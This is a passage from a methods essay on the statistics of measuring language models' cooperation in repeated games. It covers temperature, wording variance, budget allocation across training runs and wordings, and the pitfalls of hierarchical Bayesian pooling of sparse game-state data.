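A 76-point gap in overall cooperation can occur without a gap in any state-conditional rate. Suppose two copies of a model play tit-for-tat against each other. Under one wording both open with cooperation and keep cooperating, while under another both open with defection and keep defecting. Overall cooperation differs by 100 points between the wordings, but the copies follow the same rule after CC, CD, DC and DD. The audit's overall rates therefore can't distinguish a change in the opening move from a change in how the model responds to defection.

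Repeated play can therefore magnify or hide a small effect of wording. A fuller study by the same researchers, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), found that interaction between models amplified the effects of presentation in some cases and weakened them in others, depending on the model and the change. To learn how much wording affects the rate after CD, an experimenter should measure the effect there, using constructed histories in several wordings, instead of inferring it from whole games.

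### Temperature changes the rate itself

At temperature zero, a model always chooses its most likely next token, so repeated replies to one prompt are identical apart from occasional differences caused by the hardware. A hundred such replies provide roughly as much information as one. Foster therefore collected one reply per wording at temperature zero, used these replies only to compare choices between wordings, and left them out of the main analysis.

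Each temperature above zero gives a model its own rate of choosing each action. If the model chooses between two options with a single token, temperature T raises the odds at temperature 1 to the power 1/T. A model that forgives 20% of defections at temperature 1 has odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 16, or about 6%, at temperature 0.5.

| Rate at T = 1 | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
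| 20% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 33% |
| 40% | 0% | 21% | 31% | 45% |
| 60% | 100% | 79% | 69% | 55% |

The formula doesn't apply to a model that reasons before it acts, because temperature then affects every token of the reasoning and could move the final rate in either direction.

In Foster's results for immediate answers, replies varied more at higher temperatures, as expected. Between temperatures 0.25 and 1.25, the share of Qwen3.8's replies that gave the less common answer to a prompt rose from 9% to 31%. The number of prompt versions on which it gave the same answer at least 95% of the time fell from 122 of 216 to 2. Gemma 4 changed much less, with that number falling from 201 at temperature 0.25 to 152 at 1.5.

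Combining replies from several temperatures would make a sample look larger, but the average may not match the model's behavior at any of them. Researchers should therefore report temperature as a condition. In their game about a shared pool, Huynh and colleagues ran 100 games at temperature zero and 200 games with two rewordings as conditions separate from the main set. Combining settings makes sense only if the claim is about a known mixture of them, such as a product that uses one temperature for a third of its conversations and another for the rest. The researcher should then estimate the rate for each setting separately and weight it by that setting's share.

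Lower temperatures also make wordings more important. As the temperature falls, the rate under each wording moves towards 0 or 100%, so r usually rises and extra replies add less information. At very high temperatures, models start to produce unusable answers, and a rate calculated from only the valid ones would describe a selected group of replies. Foster dropped any temperature at which fewer than 95% of an initial batch of replies were valid. Qwen3.8 failed this test at 1.5, with 85% valid, and Nemotron at 1.25, with 90%.

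Experimenters can't always set the temperature. Foster, for instance, ran Claude Haiku 5.5 at its default setting. Experimenters who can't set it can at least report the model version and the dates of the queries.

### Visits within the same episode

Visits to a state within one episode share a history, an opponent and often the model's current guess about that opponent. The effective sample size formula also applies here, with W as the number of episodes and m as the number of visits in each. If r is 0.3, twenty visits to CD from twenty episodes count as twenty independent observations, while twenty from one episode count as about three. In the game that Chaipat and colleagues illustrate, the model visited DC 22 times and defected every time. Those visits are strong evidence about that episode, but they count as only one observation for estimating how often the model settles into permanent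 exploitation.

Episodes usually contain different numbers of visits, which reduces the effective sample size further. The correct m is then the sum of the squared visit counts divided by the total number of visits, which gives more weight to long runs. Suppose one episode contains 30 visits to CD and ten others contain one each. With r = 0.3, using the plain average of 3.6 visits as m would make the 40 visits equivalent to about 22 independent ones. The weighted value is 22.75, which makes them equivalent to about five.

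The correlation within an episode can also be negative. In one of Foster's treatments, models made ten decisions in a row, saw their earlier choices, and were told to choose each letter with probability one half. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, but independent choices would have produced about 12 such sequences. The model's later choices offset its earlier ones, so the share of each letter varied less between sequences than it would have if the choices were independent. Nemotron showed the opposite pattern. It chose the named letter 65% of the time overall, but 26 of its 48 sequences contained that letter eight or nine times, about twice as many as independent choices would give.

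Researchers can allow for either pattern without estimating r by treating the episode as the unit. To calculate an interval, they draw whole episodes at random with replacement, recalculate the rate each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. Foster resampled whole sequences, and Huynh and colleagues resampled whole games because the six players in a game see the same history. When two copies of one model play each other, their moves also count as one episode. But resampling needs a reasonable number of episodes that reach the state, and it can't reveal variation between wordings if every episode used the same one.

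### More episodes cannot replace more training runs

For a claim about a training method, each training run is one observation. Suppose a researcher trains one model with a moral reward and another with a selfish reward, then plays enough episodes to know each model's cooperation rate almost exactly. If cooperation rates vary between training runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 14 points. A gap of 20 points or more would occur 16% of the time even if the two rewards had the same average effect. Playing more episodes would measure the two models more precisely but would not change that probability.

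Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) provide unusually good figures on this trade-off in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* They had models write a harness, the program that gives a model its observations, memory and tools, for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzle games. Each model then revised its harness twice. They repeated the whole process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 lineages. They did not train any models, but a lineage plays the same statistical role as a training run because repeating the procedure would produce a different lineage.

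The effect of the revisions varied widely between lineages. With GPT-5.6 Sol at one effort setting, the two revisions raised the score on unseen games by 33 points in one lineage and lowered it by 11 and 15 points in the other two. Over all 27 lineages, the average gain was 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. The gains had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, so the standard error of the average was 11.92/√27, or 2.29 points.

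Some of that spread came from chance during play. Scores from ten evaluations of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. Evaluating every harness an unlimited number of times would remove this noise, but Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that the smallest average gain the study could detect with 80% power would fall only from about 6.7 points to 5.9, because the differences between lineages would remain. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take 126 lineages.

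Adding lineages is also cheaper than repeating evaluations. Evaluating every harness ten times instead of once would add about $145,000, while a study with 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 in total. This conclusion assumes the noise in a single harness is typical. If the standard deviation between repeated evaluations were 8 points instead of 4, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable gain to about 2.1 points, and repetition would be well worth paying for.

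### Dividing a budget

With all these sources of variation in one formula, a researcher can compare designs before paying for them. Suppose a study trains R models, gives each of them the same W wordings, and collects m independent replies to each. Let σ_R² be the variance between training runs, σ_W² the variance between wordings and σ_e² the remaining variance between replies. Then

variance of the estimate = σ_R²/R + σ_W²/W + σ_e²/(RWm)

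The formula assumes that a wording shifts all the trained models equally. If the shifts differ between models, the formula needs a fourth term, the variance of those unequal shifts divided by RW.

Suppose a rate near 50% has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs and 0.20 between wordings, and a residual variance of 0.20. With five runs, 12 wordings and ten samples of each combination, the variance of the estimated rate is 0.0020 from runs, 0.0033 from wordings and 0.0003 from chance variation among the 600 replies. The total is 0.0057, which gives a standard error of 0.075. Chance variation among replies accounts for only 6% of that total.

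| Design | Runs | Wordings | Samples per run and wording | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 5 | 12 | 10 | 600 | 0.075 |
| Twice the samples | 5 | 12 | 20 | 1,200 | 0.074 |
| Twice the runs | 10 | 12 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.067 |
| Twice the wordings | 5 | 24 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.062 |
| Different wordings for each run | 5 | 60 in all | 10 | 600 | 0.055 |

The last design needs no more replies than the first. Each trained model still gets 12 wordings, but no two models share any, so the study covers 60 wordings. This is the best choice for estimating one method's average rate, if the researcher can write 60 wordings that all describe the same game. For comparing two methods, giving both the same wordings is better. With the starting design for each method, the standard error of the difference is 0.068 if they share wordings and 0.106 if they don't.

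Costs determine how far to go. If a new wording costs c_W to write and check, and each reply costs c_s, the best number of replies per wording for a single model is

m = √[(c_W/c_s) × (σ_e²/σ_W²)]

With the variances above, σ_e²/σ_W² is 5, so the best m is 10 if a wording costs as much as 20 replies and about 22 if it costs as much as 100. For a fixed wording, the same formula gives the best number of replies per training run if the run's cost and variance replace the wording's. If σ_e²/σ_R² is 20 and a run costs as much as 2,000 replies, the best number is 200 replies per run. Beyond 200, the money is better spent on another run. For an experimenter who plays ordinary episodes, c_s is the cost of reaching the state once, which may be hundreds of times the cost of one query.

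When replies are cheap enough to ignore, the best number of runs is proportional to σ_R/√c_R and the best number of wordings is proportional to σ_W/√c_W, where c_R and c_W are the costs of a run and a wording. If a run costs $400 and a wording costs $25, the study should have (0.20/0.10) × √(400/25) = 8 times as many wordings as runs. Five runs and 12 wordings cost $2,300. Four runs and 28 wordings cost the same, and with five samples of each combination, or 560 replies, the standard error falls from 0.075 to 0.065.

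Studies of other kinds of evaluation lead to similar rules. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for models that grade answers and finds that more items reduce one part of it and more repeats reduce another, so the best split between items and repeats depends on the size of each part. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), choosing the numbers of questions, prompts and repeats from estimated variances roughly halved the error on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Using one prompt and adding only new questions stopped reducing the error once the questions ran out.

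### The spreads have to come from a pilot

These calculations are only as accurate as the variances used in them, and variances from another task can be badly wrong. Accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, whereas changing the wording produced a 76-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma.

A pilot study should use the same game, state, model and temperature as the main study. The state matters because cooperation after CC may be near 100% under every wording while cooperation after CD varies widely.

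The spread of the observed rates overstates the true spread, because each observed rate includes sampling error. For Qwen3.8 as Row at k = 4, the 12 observed rates in Foster's data have a variance of 0.0229. The average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1) over the wordings, which estimates the part due to sampling error, is 0.0051. Subtracting it leaves 0.0178, a standard deviation of about 13 points between wordings. (The hierarchical models in the next section estimate such variances and the rates together.)

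Small pilots estimate standard deviations poorly. If the true rates are approximately normally distributed and the pilot measures each one precisely, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated at 0.10 is 0.07 to 0.17 with 12 groups, 0.06 to 0.29 with five, and 0.05 to 0.63 with three. A pilot with three training runs therefore puts almost no upper limit on how much runs differ. A cautious plan would repeat the budget calculation with a value near the top of the interval. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.29 instead of 0.10, the starting design's standard error would be 0.14. Doubling the runs would reduce it to 0.11, while doubling the wordings would barely change it.

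## Pooling sparse data with hierarchical and Bayesian models

A researcher with three visits to CD under one wording often has other relevant data, such as visits to CD under other wordings, in other training runs or in a similar game. Partial pooling estimates all these rates together and pulls the sparse estimates towards the rest. This works well when the rates are similar, but otherwise it can remove the difference the study was designed to detect. The difference between CC and CD is the most likely to be lost.

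### How a prior and three visits combine

The simplest model of this kind, the beta-binomial, has two layers. Each wording has its own cooperation rate, and visits under that wording are independent draws with that rate. Across wordings, the rates follow a beta prior with mean μ and weight κ, which is Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ)) in the earlier notation.

If the model cooperates on k of n visits under one wording, the updated distribution for that wording's rate, or posterior, is Beta(κμ + k, κ(1 − μ) + n − k). Its mean is

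(κμ + k) / (κ + n)

This is a weighted average of the prior mean μ and the observed rate k/n, with weight n/(κ + n) on the observed rate. The prior therefore counts as much as κ extra visits.

For example, suppose a model cooperates after CD about 20% of the time under most wordings, and the researcher uses a prior with that mean and the weight of ten visits. Under a new wording, the model cooperates on two of three visits. The observed rate is 67%, but the posterior mean is (2 + 2)/(10 + 3), or 31%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 57%. If the researcher ignored the other wordings and treated all rates as equally likely beforehand, the interval would run from 19% to 93%. With 200 cooperations in 300 visits, the original prior would hardly matter, and the posterior mean would be 65%.

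The right κ depends on how much the wordings differ. The intraclass correlation is r = 1/(κ + 1), so the r of about 0.08 for Qwen3.8's immediate answers in matching pennies corresponds to a prior equivalent to 11 or 12 replies. With that prior, three replies to a new wording would get about 21% of the weight in the estimate for that wording, and forty would get about 78%. If a model always gives the same answer to a given wording, r is 1 and κ is 0, so the estimate for one wording should not move towards the others.

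Researchers can estimate μ and κ from the data by choosing the values that make the counts in all the groups most probable. For one group, the probability of k cooperations in n visits is

C(n, k) × B(κμ + k, κ(1 − μ) + n − k) / B(κμ, κ(1 − μ))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k visits from n, and B is the beta function. A fully Bayesian model instead gives μ and κ priors of their own and averages over all their plausible values. With few groups, this is safer, because the final intervals then include the uncertainty about κ.

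### How pooling across states erases a contrast

Now suppose that a model cooperates on 190 of 200 visits after its opponent cooperates and on 0 of 3 visits after its opponent defects. The overall rate is 190/203, or 94%. A researcher who treats the two situations as members of one group might use a prior worth ten visits centred on that overall rate. The posterior mean after cooperation is 95%, the same as the observed rate. After defection it is

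(9.36 + 0) / (10 + 3) = 0.72

The contrast has shrunk from the observed 95 percentage points to 23. A model that retaliated every time now appears to usually forgive, as a utilitarian would.

The researcher can't see the problem from the interval either, since it runs from 46% to 92% and excludes the rates that a retaliating model would have. The estimate would fall below 20% only after 37 defections with no cooperation.

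Yet the three visits, if independent, are strong evidence that the two rates differ, though the size of the difference remains uncertain. If the rates were equal, the chance that all three visits after defection would be among the 13 defections in the record is about 1 in 4,800 (Fisher's exact test).

The estimate after defection depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison group:

| How the researcher treats the 0 of 3 | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
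|---|---|---|
| Alone, with all rates equally likely beforehand | 20% | 1% to 60% |
| Pooled with other wordings of the same state, which average 20%; prior worth ten visits | 15% | 2% to 38% |
| Pooled with the visits after cooperation; prior worth ten visits | 72% | 46% to 92% |

Estimating the prior's weight, κ, from the data would reduce the damage. The two counts are over twenty times more probable under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely than under the prior worth ten visits at 94%, so a model that estimates κ would pool much less. But two states, or even four, reveal little about how much states vary, so the result still depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions about κ.

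### Which rates belong together

Pooling is reasonable for groups that are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data the researcher has no reason to expect a higher rate in any particular group than in another. Twelve rewordings of one CD prompt are usually exchangeable, but the states CC and CD are not, because nearly every theory of how the model plays predicts different rates for them.

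Training runs of one method are also exchangeable if they differ only in random seed, but runs of different methods are not if the study compares those methods. Pooling models trained with a selfish reward and models trained with a moral reward would pull their estimated rates together, just as pooling CC and CD would.

Deciding whether to pool data from similar games is harder. Foster combined three versions of matching pennies whose prizes differed only in scale, which reduced the margins of error from about 8.9 to 5.2 percentage points for the commercial models and from about 4.5 to 2.6 for the open-weight ones. This is complete pooling, which treats the three versions as one game, and the equilibrium prediction is the same in all three. In the prisoner's dilemma, a small change in payoffs can matter more. A self-interested player with a discount factor of 0.5 would cooperate with tit-for-tat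 when lone defection earns 4 points but not when it earns 5.

Even wordings can fall into distinct groups, as they did when Gemma 4's immediate answers always chose the option listed first. Suppose a wording lists "Top" second and none of three replies choose it. A prior worth ten replies and centred on the 50% average would still give an estimate of 38% for Top. The researcher should give the two orders separate means or estimate κ from the data, which would put it close to zero.

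### A model with states, wordings and training runs

Most studies have several kinds of groups at once, and a multilevel logistic model can include them all. It works with the logit of the cooperation rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.9 at 95% and about −1.4 at 20%. For each visit,

logit(p) = β[state] + u[wording] + v[run] + a[state, wording] + b[state, run]

The terms have these meanings:

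- β[state] is the model's typical tendency to cooperate in that state. Each state has its own value with its own broad prior, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, so a large amount of CC data cannot pull the CD estimate towards it.
- u[wording] is a wording's effect on cooperation in every state. Adding 0.5 raises a rate of 95% to 97% and a rate of 20% to 29%.
- v[run] does the same for a training run.
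- a[state, wording] is a wording's extra effect in one state. A prompt that calls defection "betrayal" might make the model less forgiving after CD and leave its play after CC alone.
- b[state, run] lets training runs differ in how they respond to a state. Two runs might both cooperate after CC while only one retaliates after CD.

The model pools data by treating the last four terms as draws from normal distributions with mean 0 and spreads σ_W, σ_R, σ_SW and σ_SR, which it estimates. If wordings have similar effects after CD, σ_SW is small and the estimates for wordings with little data move towards β[CD]. If an episode can supply several visits, the model also needs an effect for each episode.

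With this statistical model, a result of 0 out of 3 visits to CD, all under one wording and in one run, gives a posterior mean of about 22% before allowing for the varying effects. The language model's behavior after CC does not change this estimate.

Converting β[CD] to a rate gives the rate under a typical wording, which differs from the average rate over wordings. If β[CD] corresponds to 20% and the varying effects have a combined standard deviation of 1.5, the average rate is about 27%. The average is higher because raising the logit by 1.5 takes the rate from 20% up to 53%, while lowering it by 1.5 takes the rate down only to 5%. To estimate the average rate, a researcher must therefore convert each wording's prediction to a rate before averaging.

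Leaving out the interactions means assuming that every wording shifts all states equally, and evidence from other evaluations suggests that this can be badly wrong. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of this form to the scores of seven language models in 63 languages, with separate effects for models, benchmarks, languages and their combinations. On understanding tasks, differences between language models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning tasks, the largest share, 46.3%, came from the combination of benchmark and language model, so a language model's overall reasoning score was a poor guide to its score on any one benchmark.

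### Priors on the spreads, and what five runs can tell

Each spread needs a prior, and a common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. The researcher sets its scale to match how large they expect the spread to be. The next table gives, for each spread, the range that should contain 95% of wordings.

| Spread on the logit scale | Typical rate 50% | Typical rate 20% |
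|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% to 55% | 17% to 23% |
| 0.5 | 27% to 73% | 9% to 40% |
| 1 | 12% to 88% | 3% to 64% |

A half-normal prior with scale 0.1 assumes that wording barely matters. That would be a poor assumption for a game in which changing a persona from prose to a bulleted list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 points.

Data from dozens of wordings would soon correct such a prior, but data from five training runs often can't. Suppose a researcher has measured the rates after CD almost perfectly in five runs, and their logits have a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a half-normal prior with scale 1, the estimated spread between runs is 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 1.35. Under a scale of 0.1, the estimate is 0.30, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.41, which excludes the observed 0.5. The narrower prior would also cut the reported uncertainty in the training method's average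 rate by about half. More visits in each run would not change either result.

The interaction between run and state is even harder to estimate, because estimating it requires visits to CD in every run. With only two or three visits per run, the estimate of b[CD, run] mostly reflects its prior. A researcher with five runs should report each run's rate, give the average under both a narrow and a wide prior, and treat any conclusion that changes with the prior as unsettled.

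### HiBayES and its worked examples

Machine learning researchers already use hierarchical models. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) analysed two classifiers' results on many data sets jointly, which reduced the estimation error compared with averaging the results on each data set separately. For language models, the fullest guide is the UK AI Security Institute's software package, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025).

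Their first example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance at 47% (44% to 49%) on coding, from 1,257 responses, and 84% (83% to 85%) on reasoning, from 6,768. A simple average over all responses would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. A game's overall cooperation rate has the same defect as the simple average, because most visits are usually to CC.

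The model in this example partially pools the two domains, with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on the spread between them. The domains differ by about 1.8 on the logit scale, far more than is likely under that prior, but the example has thousands of responses, enough to outweigh it. Sparse game data would not be enough. Suppose a language model cooperated in 190 of 200 visits after cooperation and 0 of 3 after defection. With the same priors, its estimated cooperation rate after defection would be about 92%, even worse than the 72% above. A researcher who copied the example and replaced domains with states would get this result without any warning from the software.

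Another example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for models that work as agents. Four models attempted each task about ten times at each of several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model with one success rate for each combination of conditions fits such data poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues compared it with a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary within each combination. The parameter κ controls how much the rate varies. Its prior has a mean of ten attempts, but the data can shift the estimate. The beta-binomial model predicted the results better, and it indicated that more reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

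This example carries over to games more easily, because Foster's models were often unanimous under each wording in the same way.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equivalently if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule would cause trouble with rare states, because having little data makes an interval wide. A model that cooperates on 0 of 3 visits to CD has an interval from 0 to 53% (the shortest range holding 95% of the posterior), and one that cooperates on 60 of 200 has an interval from 24% to 37%. The rule classes these models as equivalent, and having even less data on the first would make the rule easier to satisfy. An equivalence test with a stated margin avoids this problem.

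*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the package's models with simpler methods on similar data. The models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This helps when each run is expensive, but stability is weak evidence of accuracy. The pooled 72% is also stable, since it would change by only about eight points if one of the three defections had been a cooperation.

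### Two recent tests on sparse data

Two papers from autumn 2026 measured how much pooling helps, using data sets large enough to supply nearly exact answers. Neither tested game states.

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used 104 model-benchmark pairs, each with 80 recorded attempts per task. From only a few of those attempts, they predicted quantities such as the chance that a model solves a task on all of 60 attempts. Their method models the tasks' success rates with a beta distribution or a mixture of up to four beta distributions. A mixture can represent separate clusters, such as wordings that nearly always produce cooperation and wordings that nearly always produce defection.

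| Benchmarks | Tasks | Error using each task's observed rate | Error using the beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30 to 53 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

These errors are for predictions about sixty attempts per task based on five. The observed rates predict poorly because a task with a true success rate of 95% has a 77% chance of five successes in a row, which gives an observed rate of 100%, but only a 5% chance of sixty in a row. An experimenter who saw five cooperations in five visits to CC and predicted sixty more would make the same mistake.

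When the data included at least as many attempts as the prediction covered, an unbiased direct estimate beat the mixture in all six comparisons. The mixture therefore helps mainly in extrapolating to long runs of behaviour, whereas an ordinary action rate concerns a single choice. Most fits also needed only one beta distribution, so the plain beta-binomial model would usually have done as well.

Their second test is closer to the problem of wordings, because it treats prompts as the groups and estimates how accuracy varies among them. On MMLU, with 300 answers spread over 100 prompts, the mixture's average error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a standard model of prompt and question difficulty. Three answers per prompt are far too few to estimate accuracy on any one prompt, but all 300 together can show how much accuracy varies among prompts.

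The other paper borrows from small-area estimation, which statisticians developed for surveys with few respondents in some regions. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine each group's direct estimate with a prediction from a regression across groups. The direct estimate has weight

σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is the variance of the true rates around the regression and d is the sampling variance of the direct estimate. A noisy estimate moves most of the way to the prediction, and a precise one hardly moves.

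One study estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task using only a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. It repeated this with 100 different samples. The direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 points. The best method reduced this to 5.9, and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Moving all the estimates towards a common average, with no other information, barely helped. Most of the improvement came from using earlier models' results on the same questions, and some came from grouping the task types by benchmark.

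The result suggests that an average over all four states is the least useful target for pooling in a game study, and as the earlier example showed, it can be harmful. Other models' rates in the same state might be a better predictor, if the researcher doesn't intend to compare those models. A game study can also use the nested grouping, by letting different long histories that end in CD share information with one another but not with histories that end in CC.

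But extra structure does not always help. On a second data set, of people's ratings of chatbot answers, grouping reduced the error when the only other information was an AI judge's scores, but increased it when the regression included details of the conversations.

### Estimating strategies instead of rates

Economists who study repeated games often skip the separate rates and ask which familiar strategies the players follow. The strategy frequency estimation method works as follows:

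1. The researcher lists candidate strategies, such as always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game.
2. Each player follows one strategy but makes the opposite move by mistake with probability ε in every round.
3. If a player's moves match strategy j in m of T rounds, the probability of those moves under that strategy is P_j = (1 − ε)^m × ε^(T − m).
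4. If a share π_j of players follows each strategy, the probability of one player's record is the sum of π_j × P_j over all the strategies. The method chooses the shares and ε that make the records of all players together most probable.

As an example, take ten rounds in which the opponent defects only in round five. The model defects in round six and cooperates in every other round. With ε at 5%, the record has these probabilities:

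| Strategy | Matching moves | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Always cooperate | 9 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Grim trigger | 6 of 10 | 0.000005 |

One act of retaliation favours tit-for-tat over unconditional cooperation by 19 to 1, and the return to cooperation all but rules out grim trigger.

If the opponent never defects and the model always cooperates, all three strategies match ten moves out of ten, and the record has a probability of 0.60 under each. The method then cannot estimate what share of the players uses each strategy, even with a thousand more such games. A population of only unconditional cooperators fits as well as one with a third of each type, or one with no unconditional cooperators at all.

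*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) shows how common this is in practice. In the study, 234 people played repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2, with or without a chance to chat. Only rounds that follow a defection help distinguish the cooperative strategies, and chat made such rounds scarce. The table gives the estimated strategy shares for GPT-5.2.

| | No chat | Chat before each game | Chat before every round |
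|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| **Grim trigger** | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| **Always cooperate** | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| **Rounds that follow a defection** | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% |

Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changes in GPT-5.2's estimated strategies to the histories it faced. This is much more plausible than the literal reading of the estimates, which is that a chance to talk before the game made GPT-5.2 much less forgiving. Tit-for-tat can be distinguished from grim trigger only when an opponent defects and then cooperates again, and this happened in few of the games with chat. The estimates for people have the same weakness. With chat before every round, the share of unconditional cooperators was 25.5 points higher among people playing GPT-5.2 than among people playing another person, but the interval runs from −1 to 52 points.

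*Nicer Than Humans* analyzed language models with a version of the method that scores each game separately against every strategy and averages the scores. The scores need not add up to one, so several strategies can score highly on the same peaceful game, and the tie is at least visible.

The method does preserve the contrast between states that was lost by pooling across them. Each strategy predicts a different pattern across states, so 0 of 3 cooperations after defection favours tit-for-tat over unconditional cooperation by 19³, or nearly 7,000 to 1. This ratio depends on the assumption that ε is the same in every state, and hence that a tit-for-tat player forgives exactly 5% of defections. A model that forgives 20% fits none of the candidate strategies. The method would classify it as tit-for-tat and treat its forgiveness as error, even though the researcher may have wanted to measure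 that forgiveness.

### Checking a pooled estimate

The most direct check is to simulate data with known rates. A researcher could set the true rate at 95% after cooperation and 20% after defection, generate 200 visits to the first state and 3 to the second, run the planned analysis, and repeat this many times. If the analysis pools across states, its average estimate after defection would be about 77%, and its 95% interval would never contain the true 20%, regardless of the outcomes of the three visits. An interval computed by assuming that all rates are equally likely beforehand would contain it 99% of the time.

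Simulation also shows that intervals pooled across wordings can fail for an unusual wording, which is the one the researcher most wants to notice. If most wordings produce 20% cooperation but one produces 80%, and the prior is worth ten visits, the interval for that wording excludes 80% after three visits, whatever their results. The intervals are still reliable on average over wordings drawn from the prior.

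Changing the prior takes less work. The researcher repeats the analysis with other weights, centres and spreads, and reports the results side by side. The researcher can also calculate how probable the data are under the prior itself. The prior worth ten visits at 94% cooperation gives three defections in a row a probability of 0.2%, a clear sign that it doesn't suit the state.

The strongest check of the pooled analysis is how well it predicts new visits. For 25 more constructed CD prompts, it would predict about 18 cooperations, whereas a model that forgives 20% of defections would cooperate about five times. To test predictions for new wordings or training runs, the researcher should hold out whole wordings or runs, because replies under a familiar wording are easier to predict. The researcher should also score each state separately. In the 203-visit example, pooling across states barely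 changes the predictions for 200 of the visits, so a single overall score could make the pooled and unpooled analyses look equally good.

Held-out rates also contain sampling error. Kawano and colleagues found that ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, estimated the chosen method's error at several times its true value. After they corrected for the noise in the held-out estimates, the score was close to the true error.

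Bayesian software also reports diagnostics, such as whether several independent chains of random draws agree. Luettgau and colleagues rightly require these diagnostics, but passing them only shows that the software fitted the specified model correctly, and the analysis that produces 72% would pass them all.

### The case against Bayesian defaults

A frequentist judges a method by how often its intervals contain the true rate in repeated studies. By this standard, a default prior is a risk many users won't notice. Arawjo takes this approach and chose his software's default methods by simulating their performance. He found that one Bayesian method for comparing paired yes-or-no results, designed for small samples, performs worse beyond about 125 items. He also notes that multilevel models, which researchers with sparse data usually have in mind, are hard to fit to small samples.

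Bayesians reply that every analysis makes assumptions and that a prior at least states them explicitly. Luettgau and colleagues point out that other researchers can criticise a stated prior, and that treating every performance level as equally likely is itself often unreasonable. This argument depends on researchers stating and defending their choice of priors and model structure, as *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) advised, so it does not support using defaults that they never examine.

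Bayesians and frequentists disagree less than one might expect from their labels. Multilevel models don't have to be Bayesian. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, found that well-specified multilevel models gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods, with more efficient estimates of uncertainty. Multilevel models need more assumptions but provide ways to check some of them. Arawjo's software includes intervals with Bayesian origins because they did well in his simulations. Kawano and colleagues fit Bayesian models and then test them by the frequentist standard of coverage.

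That combination suits game data well. A researcher who has visits to one state under 12 or more wordings can pool them and show by simulation that the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. A researcher who has only the three visits to CD has nothing suitable to pool them with, and the interval from 1% to 60% is a fair summary of that data.

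## Conflicting claims about model objectives, and what their sample sizes support

Published claims about how language models play the prisoner's dilemma often conflict. Akata and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 unforgiving, while *Nicer Than Humans* found two other models especially forgiving. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes an OpenAI model as an unconditional cooperator, although its figures imply that the model retaliated five times out of six.

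Some conflicting claims about model objectives arise because the samples were too small to give adequate power. More arise because researchers compared different states, opponents or prompts, and a few of the disputed differences are real.

| Claim | Data behind it | Verdict | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini cooperates unconditionally in very short games (Payne and Alloui-Cros) | 6 visits to CD (inferred) | Contradicted | Almost unvisited state |
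| Gemini forgives less as games get shorter (Payne and Alloui-Cros) | About 59 visits to CD in one condition (inferred) | Not shown | Sampling noise |
| Gemini defects when games are very short (Payne and Alloui-Cros) | About 1,080 opening moves (inferred) | Holds | Real difference |
| Moral strategies carry over to other games (Tennant and colleagues) | 250 decisions per game and reward | Utilitarian one fails the deciding test | Situation absent from training |
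| Models trained on their own payoff play selfishly (Tennant and colleagues) | 250 decisions per game and reward | Reverses when labels are swapped | One wording |
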